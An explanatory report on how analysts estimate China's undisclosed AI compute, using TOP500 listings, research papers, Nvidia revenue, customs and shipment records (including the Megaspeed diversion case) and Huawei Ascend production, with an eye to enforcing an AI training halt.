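# Estimating undisclosed national AI compute

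## What counts as undisclosed AI compute, and what the TOP500 list shows

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips specialized for training and running AI models. Most of it is in data centers, which hold from a few hundred to several hundred thousand of these chips, along with their power supply and cooling. Some owners announce how many chips they have and where, but others publish little or nothing, and some governments release no usable national figure. Outside analysts estimate the missing figures by counting the chips that entered a country or left its factories, checking the total against other evidence, searching for the buildings, and working out how much compute they still cannot locate. Nearly all the published research on these gaps concerns China.

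Undisclosed compute is compute whose quantity, location or owner nobody has publicly reported. The owner may not be hiding anything; a bank that runs a few thousand chips and never mentions them has undisclosed compute. Concealed compute is the subset whose owner is trying to keep it from being found. A method that finds compute when the owner merely stays quiet may fail when the owner disguises the building.

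### How much, where and who

Three questions about a country's compute need different evidence. Trade records, company accounts and factory output can show how much it has. Satellite images, building permits and power connections can show where the chips are. Who uses them is the hardest to determine from outside, and the evidence comes from contracts, ownership records and research papers. Answering one question rarely answers the others. Customs data can show that a country imported 100,000 chips but not which city they went to. A satellite image can show a large new building with rows of cooling units but not what is inside. And a company can train its models on chips that it rents from somebody else, perhaps in another country.

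Some proposals for governing advanced AI include a halt, a coordinated order to stop specified AI training or operation. A halt works only on compute that somebody can locate, because officials have to know where to deliver the order to the operator and where to send an inspector to confirm that the chips are idle or the power is off.

The unlocated remainder is a country's estimated national compute minus the compute tied to known sites. If a country has an estimated 3 million chips and analysts have tied 1 million of them to known sites, the unlocated remainder is 2 million. Narrowing the estimated total from a range of 2.5 to 3.5 million to exactly 3 million would not locate any more chips. The total is still useful because, without it, inspectors who had closed every site on their list could not tell whether they were finished.

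The third question also matters for a halt, though less directly. A halt order has to reach someone with authority over the machines, and any exemption, such as one for weather forecasting, depends on knowing what the machines are doing.

### Units: FLOP/s, precision and H100-equivalents

Analysts measure compute in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine performs each second. A teraflop/s is a trillion operations per second, a petaflop/s is a thousand trillion, and an exaflop/s is a million trillion.

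Such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing the numerical precision, which is the number of bits the machine uses to store each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number about three. Simulations of weather or airflow usually need 64 bits because small rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps. Neural networks need much less precision, and developers train them mostly at 16 bits or fewer. Chips run faster at low precision, by an amount that depends on their design. Nvidia rates its H100, a data-center chip commonly used as a reference for comparing AI hardware, at about 67 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic and about 989 in 16-bit. That is a ratio of nearly 15, while other processors gain only a factor of four.

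H100-equivalents (H100e) express AI compute as the number of H100s with the same total rated performance. The figure is the number of chips times one chip's rating, divided by the H100's rating at the same precision. For example, a thousand chips with half the H100's rating equal 500 H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory or networking, so two clusters with equal H100e can differ considerably in actual performance.

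### The TOP500 and China's years at the top

For a long time, the TOP500 was the closest thing to a public register of the world's large computers. It ranks the 500 fastest machines, and its organizers have published it every June and November since 1993. Entry is voluntary, so the list omits any machine whose operator doesn't submit a result. Jack Dongarra, the American computer scientist who introduced the Linpack benchmark used for the ranking and co-founded the list, explained in South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* that operators run the benchmark and submit the result to the list's website.

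Linpack has the machine solve a huge system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Solving *n* equations in *n* unknowns by the standard method takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the running time. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives an *n* of 37,647,359 for LineShine, the Chinese machine that now leads the list. A problem of that size takes about 3.6 × 10²² operations, or roughly four and a half hours at the measured speed of 2.198 exaflop/s.

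China used to participate eagerly in the TOP500. Its Tianhe-2A ranked first from 2013 to 2015, and its Sunway TaihuLight ranked first in 2016 and 2017. According to the National Science Board (2022), which advises the US government on science, China's share of listed systems rose from 8% in 2010 to 35% in 2021, while the US share fell from 55% to 30%. OC3D's *China has now surpassed the US in the world’s TOP500 Supercomputer list* covers an earlier list on which China had 202 systems to the US's 143 and also led in combined performance.

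Those counts were unreliable even then, because they partly reflected how eager people were to submit systems. Of the 41 new systems in November 2022, HPCwire attributed 27 to the Chinese manufacturer Lenovo, most of them commercial cloud systems that Lenovo had split up to get more listings.

### How China's largest machines went missing

China's next generation of supercomputers never appeared on the TOP500 list. By mid-2022 China had completed prototypes of three exascale computers, which can reach at least one exaflop/s: Sunway OceanLight, Tianhe-3, and a third from Sugon, a manufacturer backed by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Dongarra said at the time that the list's organizers had received no benchmark runs from OceanLight or Tianhe-3. The American machine Frontier became the first exascale system on the list.

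The usual explanation is sanctions, and it rests on testimony from inside and outside China. *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, in the South China Morning Post, quotes an unnamed Chinese scientist involved in the project, who said that Chinese institutions had "halted indefinitely" their submissions because of trade frictions with the United States. By then, Washington had put at least 12 Chinese supercomputing organizations on an export blacklist, including Sugon and the center in Wuxi that developed TaihuLight. Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* reports Dongarra's speculation that holding first place might provoke the United States into restricting technology further. A commentary in Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, gave the same reason.

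None of this is an official statement, and China's science ministry did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Zhou Yu, a geographer at Vassar College, doubted that anyone could yet infer an order from China's leadership, since some Chinese universities were still submitting data. But the explanation fits the pattern of submissions, because operators withheld the machines most likely to attract sanctions while Lenovo's commercial clusters continued to appear on the list.

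That pattern also explains the confusion over when China stopped submitting systems. Jon Peddie Research (2026) dates the last Chinese submission to 2019. The unnamed scientist described the halt as already in force in mid-2022. *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions* (Hsiao) links the decline to Washington's blacklisting of the manufacturer Inspur in March 2023.

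China continued to submit some new systems to the TOP500 after 2019. HPCwire counted two in November 2022, both from Lenovo, and TechSpot counted one more in 2023. China reported no new machines in June 2024, according to TOP500's *Frontier keeps top spot, but Aurora officially becomes the second exascale machine*, and TOP500 recorded none on the next two lists. When a Chinese machine appeared in June 2026, The Express Tribune (2026) called it the country's first listing in three years, which puts the previous new entry in June 2023. So China was withholding its leading machines by 2022 at the latest, and it submitted no new machines between mid-2023 and mid-2026.

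Without new entries, China's count on the TOP500 list fell from 173 systems in June 2022 to 134 in June 2023, 80 in June 2024 and 46 in June 2025. The score needed for 500th place rises with every edition, so older machines drop off the list even if they are still running. An analyst who mistook the count for a measure of capacity would have concluded that China lost nearly three quarters of its supercomputing in three years.

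### China's own list, and what research papers give away

China also publishes a domestic ranking, the Top 100, which is also incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List* found that operators had deployed 21 of the top 50 machines in the 2023 edition between 2021 and 2023. The leading entry, which was missing from the TOP500, has a Linpack result of 487.94 petaflop/s. That is about five times as fast as TaihuLight, which was still the fastest Chinese machine on the TOP500 in November 2024. But the domestic list contained no exascale machine, and Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* reported that the 2024 edition had no new systems.

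Scientific papers were more informative than either ranking. Researchers who run a simulation on a large machine want credit for it and describe the hardware, so outsiders can learn a machine's specifications even if nobody submits a benchmark. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) reports that the new Sunway machine has 102,400 nodes (a node is one server-like unit), each with a theoretical peak of 13.824 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 55.296 in 16-bit. The whole machine's rated peak is therefore about 1.42 exaflop/s at 64 bits and 5.66 at 16 bits. The 16-bit figure is equivalent to about 5,700 H100e.

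LineShine can be used to test this kind of inference. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (April 2026) describes LineShine as having 20,480 nodes, each with two 60.3-teraflop/s processors, which implies a peak of 2.47 exaflop/s. The TOP500 entry two months later listed a peak of 2.74 exaflop/s, because the listed machine had 22,680 nodes. An estimate based on the paper would have been about 10% too low, which is a small error for this field.

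The same paper reports runs on a second machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which has 5,632 nodes and which the paper describes as exascale. The tenth-placed system on the 2026 lists scores 0.435 exaflop/s, so an exascale machine would easily have made the top ten, but this one does not appear there.

Papers are limited as evidence because they cover machines that academics are allowed to write about. Military laboratories and companies training commercial models don't usually publish papers about theirs.

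### The return: LineShine in 2026

LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, entered the TOP500 list at No. 1 on June 23, 2026. It scored 2.198 exaflop/s, ahead of the 1.809 scored by El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (TOP500, 2026) puts its power draw at about 42.2 megawatts. TOP500's record of the system gives 2025 as the installation year, so even the top-ranked machine existed for some months before it appeared on the list.

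LineShine has an unusual design, with no graphics processors or separate AI accelerators. It runs on the LX2, a custom 304-core processor with built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic. Its appearance on the list is consistent with the sanctions explanation, since an operator that can do without foreign parts has less to lose from publicity than one that depends on them. *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026), published in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, presents the machine as proof of self-reliance under a technological blockade. Tom's Hardware likewise read the submission as a statement about sanctions. Dongarra notes that the operators have not said who made the processor or by what fabrication process, the facts an analyst counting China's domestic chip output would most like to have.

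China did not resume wide disclosure after LineShine joined the list. LineShine kept first place in November 2026, but TOP500 (2026) noted no other big new system from China. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) picked out one smaller new entry, CTyun HPC, a cloud system from state-owned China Telecom that combines processors from Hygon with accelerators from MetaX, both Chinese chip companies. Even so, Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported 18 Chinese systems in November, down from the 30 listed for June in Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). Only 27 systems on the whole list were new. Each new system displaces an older one, and China added at least one, so at least 13 of the 27 systems that dropped out must have been Chinese.

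### Why the list was never a census of AI compute

Even if every Chinese supercomputer center had kept submitting faithfully, the list would still have missed most of the country's AI compute, as LineShine shows. Besides Linpack, its operators ran HPL-MxP, a benchmark that does most of the work in low precision and then refines the answer to 64-bit accuracy. On HPL-MxP, LineShine scored 7.92 exaflop/s and placed fourth. Estimates of its size in H100s vary widely depending on which of its figures is divided by the H100's ratings.

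| Measure of LineShine | Exaflop/s | H100 rating used | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated peak, 64-bit | 2.74 | 67 teraflop/s | about 41,000 |
| Rated peak, 16-bit | about 11 | 989 teraflop/s | about 11,000 |
| HPL-MxP score | 7.92 | 989 teraflop/s | about 8,000 |

Measured by the 16-bit figures, which are the relevant ones for AI work, the world's top-ranked supercomputer, LineShine, is worth around 8,000 to 11,000 H100s. Published estimates of China's national AI compute run to millions of H100e. The LineShine figure is rough because it compares the machine's benchmark score, which measures what it achieved on one long calculation, with the H100's rated peak, which no chip reaches in practice. This somewhat understates LineShine. Using rated peaks for both raises the result by about 40%, which is small compared with the more than hundredfold gap between LineShine and the national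 estimates.

Ranking by 64-bit speed also puts machines in the wrong order for AI. SoftBank's CHIE-4 in Japan, which uses Nvidia's newer B200 chips, ranked 21st in June 2026, with about a sixteenth of LineShine's Linpack score. But TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists its mixed-precision benchmark result as 3.3 exaflop/s, more than 40% of LineShine's.

Most owners of AI clusters have never submitted them to the TOP500. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) estimated that any installation with at least ten of Nvidia's DGX H100 servers, or 80 chips, could make the list, and inferred from Nvidia's sales that many customers have such systems but don't care about being listed. Microsoft, however, did submit Eagle, an H100 system in seventh place. A system's absence from the list doesn't imply secrecy. The Next Platform (2025) names the National Center for Supercomputing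 Applications at the University of Illinois as a boycotter alongside China's national laboratories, though the Illinois center is not suspected of hiding a computer. Newer databases catalog AI clusters directly, but they also have large gaps.

The November 2026 TOP500 list includes 18 systems in China. If an official used the list to enforce a halt there, shutting down LineShine, by far the largest of the 18, would remove about 11,000 H100e, well under 1% of a national stock in the millions.

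## Counting imported chips from company accounts and customs records

Legal imports are the easiest part of a supply-side estimate, which adds up the chips a country bought, made and smuggled. A supercomputer's operator can keep it secret, but Nvidia is a listed company and has to report its sales every quarter. An analyst can convert that revenue into a number of chips, and then into H100 equivalents (H100e). Customs records cover the same trade. They are messier, but they include the third countries through which many chips travel, and sometimes the name of the company that received them.

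### From revenue to chips

The conversion takes one line:

H100e = (revenue from a chip ÷ its average price) × (the chip's rating ÷ the H100's rating)

The hard part is gathering the input data, because Nvidia does not consistently report sales by model and rarely discloses prices. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, publishes the most detailed estimates. Its AI Chip Sales explorer, an online database, estimates how many chips each major vendor has sold, and its AI Chip Owners explorer divides those chips among their buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists the sources as earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and press reports.

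Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales explorer starts with the revenue of Nvidia's data center division, which the company splits into "compute" and "networking" (the switches and cables that connect chips). Compute revenue grew from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip models using executives' remarks to investors. For example, Nvidia disclosed $11 billion of revenue from Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, for the quarter ending January 2025, which was about a third of data center revenue.

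Prices are the weaker input, with reports of what an H100 cost in 2024 ranging from about $20,000 to $40,000. Part of the spread arises because some buyers purchase bare chips and others purchase complete servers. In one cost breakdown, an eight-chip server costs 38% more than its eight chips alone. Epoch AI assumes an average price of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024.

Estimators account for this uncertainty by having a computer pick a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculate the total, and repeat both steps many times. Epoch AI reports the median result and a 90% interval, the range it considers 90% likely to contain the true value.

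Outsiders have had one good opportunity to test the method against Nvidia's own figures. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors nearly cancel, so the model's total chip count is within 3% of Huang's. In H100e, the model is about 7% low because it undercounts Blackwell chips, each of which is worth about 2.5 H100s. That is still very good for an outside estimate, and Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Sales* that it is more confident about Nvidia than about any other vendor. Huang's figures exclude China, so they can't confirm the model's estimates for China.

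### The H20, worked through

Since October 2022 the United States has required licenses to export the fastest AI chips to China. Nvidia responded by designing slower models that stayed under the limits. The last of these was the H20, which it sold from February 2024 to April 2025. The H20 is the simplest case for an analyst because Nvidia made it for one country. Nearly all the revenue from it came from China, apart from about $500 million from a customer elsewhere.

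Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In 2024, the press reported prices of $12,000 to $15,000 per chip. Epoch AI's central assumptions are about $12,200 for 2024 and $11,400 for 2025. At $12,000 each, $18 billion buys 1.5 million chips.

Epoch AI converts chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) using performance at 8-bit precision. The H20 is rated at 296 teraflop/s and the H100 at 1,979, so each H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100. The 1.5 million chips therefore come to about 225,000 H100e. Epoch AI's own figure is about 220,000.

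The estimate depends heavily on the average price per chip. At $10,000, the same revenue would imply 1.8 million chips, or 270,000 H100e; at $15,000, it would imply 1.2 million chips, or 180,000 H100e. Analysts cited by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion, which implies a price near the middle of that range. This is only a partial check because Epoch AI drew on the same reporting when it chose its prices.

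The conversion to H100e also ignores the H20's fast memory. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed, but answering users' requests often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that an H20 may beat an H100 at this task. An official could reasonably use the figure of 220,000 when planning a halt to model training, but for a halt to running models it would understate what the chips can do.

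### Everything China bought legally

ChinaTalk applied Epoch AI's data to every foreign AI chip that Chinese customers could legally buy. The counts below are rounded.

| Chip | Chips sold to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (to October 2022) | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 (to October 2023) | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 (to October 2023) | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 (to April 2025) | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
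| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Total | about 1.97 million | about 460,000 |

The H20 makes up three quarters of the chips but less than half of the compute, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of compute. ChinaTalk's 90% interval for total compute is 395,000 to 570,000 H100 equivalents. Most of that uncertainty comes from the oldest chip, the A100, because Nvidia sold the same model worldwide and analysts have to guess what share went to China. Epoch AI assumes 10% to 20%. For the A800 and H800, it infers the number of chips from China's share of Nvidia's data center sales, which was 19% in the relevant period.

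This is the most reliable number in the field, but it ends in 2025. The United States stopped sales of the H20 that April and allowed them again in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. The United States later licensed exports of the H200, a full-strength Hopper chip. None had shipped by the end of January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the owners explorer. ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its count that spring because they were unconfirmed.

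Any later H200 deliveries would add to the total quickly because the H200 has the same arithmetic rating as the H100. A delivery of 100,000 would add 100,000 H100e, nearly half of what all the H20s contributed. Nvidia sells the H200 worldwide, as it did the A100, so deliveries to China would also be harder to count unless the company reports its Chinese sales separately.

By November 2026, US policy was tightening again. A new Commerce Department rule requires a license for advanced AI chips going to data centers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to limit Chinese companies' use of them. Congress was also close to passing bills to restrict China's access to chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

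### What the owners explorer leaves out

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure includes legal imports and chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. It excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately, and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

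Timing also introduces error into estimates based on revenue. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data center. A revenue-based estimate can therefore include chips that are not yet in use. It also omits chips that Nvidia has made but not yet delivered, and the company's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

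For the purposes of a halt, the largest omission is the chips' location. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that the project does not cover which countries the chips are in, although most Chinese-owned chips are likely to be in China. The "China" category is not broken down by company.

Nvidia was paid for smuggled chips, so its revenue and the world total already include them, but they are attributed to the wrong owner. Epoch AI assumes that none came from the sales it credits to the largest US cloud companies, and that most passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud firms.

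### Billing country, shipping country and final location

Nvidia's accounts also break revenue down by country, but this breakdown is not a reliable guide to where the chips went. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's revenue in Singapore rose from $2.3 billion in fiscal 2023 to $23.7 billion in fiscal 2025, or about 18% of the company's total that year. At $30,000 a chip, the fiscal 2025 figure would equal nearly 800,000 H100s, an implausible number for a city-state with limited land and power.

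Nvidia's accounts overstate Singapore's chip imports because Nvidia assigned revenue to the country where the customer received the invoice, and many multinational companies handle purchasing through Singapore. Nvidia put shipments to Singapore-based customers at only 2% of revenue. A senior Singaporean official put chips physically shipped to the country at under 1%, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). On either figure, at least eight ninths of the apparent imports went elsewhere.

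Even the shipping address may not show where a chip ends up. Diversion means sending exported chips to a prohibited buyer or destination instead of the declared one, and it can begin with a domestic sale. The Wire China describes a buyer named Hsu who agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from the computer maker Lenovo for about $160 million. Lenovo treated this as a domestic American sale and says Hsu falsified his identity and paperwork. Chips from the order then went by air to Singapore and Hong Kong, but an analyst working from the sales accounts would have counted them as being in the United States.

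### What the customs codes cover

Customs records show where goods are shipped rather than where they are invoiced. Nearly every country classifies traded goods under the Harmonized System, which assigns each type of product a six-digit code. AI hardware falls mainly under four of these codes, each of which also covers a lot of ordinary electronics.

| Code | Official category | AI hardware | Other goods |
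|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Computer processing units | Complete AI servers | Web servers, desktop computers without screens |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Some accelerator cards | Gaming graphics cards, adapter cards |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts | Boards carrying AI chips | Motherboards, cases, laptop parts |
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare AI chips | Phone processors, chips for washing machines |

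The codes mix these goods because they classify products by function, regardless of speed. Countries add their own digits, but these vary by country, so international comparisons usually have to use only the first six.

Unit values help to separate AI servers from ordinary ones. The unit value is the declared value of a shipment, or of a month's trade, divided by the number of items. An eight-chip H100 server cost around $270,000 in 2023, while an ordinary server might cost $10,000. Suppose a country imports 10,000 servers for $1 billion, an average of $100,000 each. If those two prices are right, about 3,460 of the machines must be AI servers, containing about 27,700 chips.

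The result is sensitive to the assumed price. If AI servers cost $350,000, the same totals imply only about 21,200 chips. Differences in how importers declare hardware add to the uncertainty. A modern Nvidia rack holds 72 chips, and one importer may declare it as a single item while another declares its parts separately.

Mirror trade data consists of the exporter's and importer's records of the same shipment. Small gaps between the two are normal because importers usually include freight and insurance in the value while exporters leave them out, and because a shipment that leaves in March may arrive in April. A large and lasting gap can mean that goods went somewhere other than their declared destination.

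The comparison can be misleading for AI chips. Importing countries generally list the country that made the goods as their origin, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. A server built in Taiwan and forwarded to China through Malaysia can therefore appear in China's statistics as Taiwanese, which creates a mismatch even if every declaration is honest. Smugglers can also avoid creating a mismatch by misdescribing the cargo at both ends.

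### What national statistics showed about Malaysia

Malaysia is the most discussed example. It imported about $6.45 billion of GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that Nvidia makes) in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. In March, Malaysia recorded $1.96 billion in GPU imports, and Taiwan, where manufacturers assemble many GPU servers, recorded $1.87 billion in exports of computing systems to Malaysia. The categories may not match exactly, but the two figures agree to within about 5%, so the surge was probably not a clerical error.

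From February to April, the imports to Malaysia came to $5.33 billion. A report covered by TrendForce, a market research firm, compared this with the $43 billion Nvidia expected to earn that quarter, which puts Malaysia's share at about an eighth. Spent entirely on Blackwell servers at $45,000 per chip, the $5.33 billion would have bought nearly 120,000 chips.

The report acknowledged that the statistics could not show where the chips went next. Observers suspected that traders were forwarding them to China. But Malaysia was also building large data centers, some of them for Chinese customers who could legally rent chips outside China. Buyers also had good reason to import early, because a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to begin on May 15, 2025, until the Trump administration scrapped it. The monthly totals fit all of these explanations equally well.

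### Shipment records

Shipment-level records are much more detailed. Each line describes one consignment and may include the sender, recipient, goods description, quantity and value. Commercial firms compile these records from customs declarations and shipping documents in countries where they can get them, and sell access. An analyst can search the records for "A100" or "H100" instead of relying on tariff codes.

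All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) shows how specific the results can be. In July and October 2024, Etron Vietnam Technologies sent 8 and 16 A100s, respectively, to Elb International in Hong Kong. Company records and press reports tied both firms to the same Chinese electronics group, whose parent company is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange. This is strong evidence about the route and the buyer, but it covers only 24 chips.

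The largest study of this kind also covers only a small part of the trade it investigates. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough for perhaps 500 chips. C4ADS considers this almost certainly an undercount because it counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, so it would miss any that a smuggler declared as "computer parts".

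A company's trade records can reveal chip movements that individual shipment records don't mention. In earlier work with The New York Times, C4ADS identified a Vietnamese firm that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips, and then found it sending similar hardware onward. This pattern of trade can link the onward shipments to the chips even if the records of those shipments don't mention them. But the hardware sent onward may not be the hardware that was imported, and the inference weakens with every sale between the first importer and the last recipient.

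### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, is the best test so far of using customs records to count imported chips. It began as part of a Chinese gaming company, became independent in 2023, and within three years was the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Its customers include the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which US rules allowed to rent the chips as long as they stayed outside China.

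Reporters used shipment records to estimate Megaspeed's purchases. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* used data from the firm ImportGenius and found that Megaspeed's Malaysian unit had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products. Two months later, in December 2025, Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion, according to Thairath's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Bloomberg used both Malaysian and Indonesian records, which ran through November. The difference between the two totals shows how much an estimate depends on which records an analyst buys.

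The $4.6 billion in Bloomberg's count covered at least 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them Blackwells. That is about $34,000 each, a plausible price for this mix. Bloomberg also had an inventory of installed hardware, which analysts almost never get. Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's data centers and cataloged servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

The gap is 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. Epoch AI assumes that most of the missing chips are Blackwells and estimates that together they equal about 111,000 H100e, half the compute of all the H20s that China bought legally.

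Taken at face value, the gap shows that Megaspeed's recorded imports exceeded what Nvidia cataloged at the sites, but not that the difference went to China. The other chips could have been in storage waiting for a building with enough power, at a site that nobody inspected, or with another buyer in the region. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers, and Epoch AI's model of smuggling includes the possibility that none of the 50,000 reached China.

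The two counts also have to use the same unit. A Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, and Nvidia has sometimes counted each piece as a GPU, so comparing a count of packages with a count of pieces could create or hide a gap of this size.

In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said that the chips were "where they are supposed to be", but a month later it said that it had identified "substantially" all of them. According to *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, inspectors saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centers. Nvidia said that it had also checked separate warehouses, but would not say whether the rest of the chips were there.

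That refusal matters because the published figures are hard to reconcile without the warehouses. If more than half of the 136,000 imported chips were Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 were other models, so a catalog of 86,000 imported chips would have to include at least 18,000 Blackwells.

Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the company also said it had cooperated with US inspections and had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. An independently checked census with serial numbers could settle most of the question.

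The authorities have not settled it either. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on its export blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of their involvement in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department did not state that any diversion had occurred.

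The customs records would still have been useful to someone enforcing a halt. They linked an anonymous part of Nvidia's revenue to a named company with 50,000 chips to account for, so an enforcer would have known where to start asking questions. But such information goes out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that the operator of a Malaysian site ended Megaspeed's contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company. An older inventory of that building may now be wrong about whether the chips are still there and who runs them.

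Import records do not show whether chips later left the country. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry and customs service began looking for evidence that chips imported by Megaspeed's local unit had gone to other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). A matching export declaration would show that the chips left and where they were supposed to go. If somebody shipped them out under a false description, the customs service may have to find them among exports declared as ordinary computer parts.

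## Counting chips made at home

When a Chinese factory makes an AI chip for a Chinese customer, the chip does not cross a border, so there is no customs record of it. Huawei, the telecommunications company that designs China's leading AI chips (the Ascend series), also does not disclose how many it sells. Analysts therefore have to estimate the number from how many chips the factories could have made.

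This matters more now that China has largely stopped importing Nvidia chips legally. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI compute, measured by rated FLOP/s. Nvidia's licensed H200s did little to reverse this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* describes a customs stalemate in which US licenses required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips mainly abroad. The newsletter AI Central reported that the US commerce secretary confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that by autumn Huawei's Eric Xu was saying Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, though the company conceded that market data were hard to collect.

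### From wafers to finished chips

Chip factories print many copies of a circuit on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimeters across, then cut the wafer into pieces called dies. A finished AI chip is a package that holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, needs two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM, so whichever part runs out first limits production.

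The first input is the number of wafers the factory starts each month. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most Ascends. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Most of that capacity goes to other products, such as phone processors, and the share for Ascends is a guess. The example below assumes 10,000 wafers a month for Ascends.

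Each of the 910C's logic dies covers about 665 square millimeters, so a wafer holds about 80, not counting the incomplete ones at its edge.

Yield, the share of dies that work, is much less certain. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* covers a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and gives SMIC's yield as 20%. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) says only that it is below 50%, compared with 90% at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Packaging ruins more chips; the think tank's industry sources said about 75% of 910Cs survive it.

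The last step is conversion to H100e. At 16-bit precision the 910C has a rating of about 800 teraflop/s, or 0.8 of an H100.

| Step, for one year | At 20% yield | At 50% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Dies printed | 9.6 million | 9.6 million |
| Working dies | 1.92 million | 4.8 million |
| Pairs of dies | 960,000 | 2.4 million |
| Packages that survive | 720,000 | 1.8 million |
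| H100e | about 580,000 | about 1.4 million |

These totals assume unlimited memory. Patel and colleagues expected China's largest memory maker, CXMT, to produce only about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 910Cs. About 190,000 of them would survive packaging, for a total of 150,000 H100e. The result is the same at either yield, because even at the lower yield SMIC would make far more logic dies than Huawei could use.

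The estimate therefore depends most on memory supply. Each additional million memory stacks adds about 75,000 H100e, while a higher yield adds nothing until the memory shortage ends.

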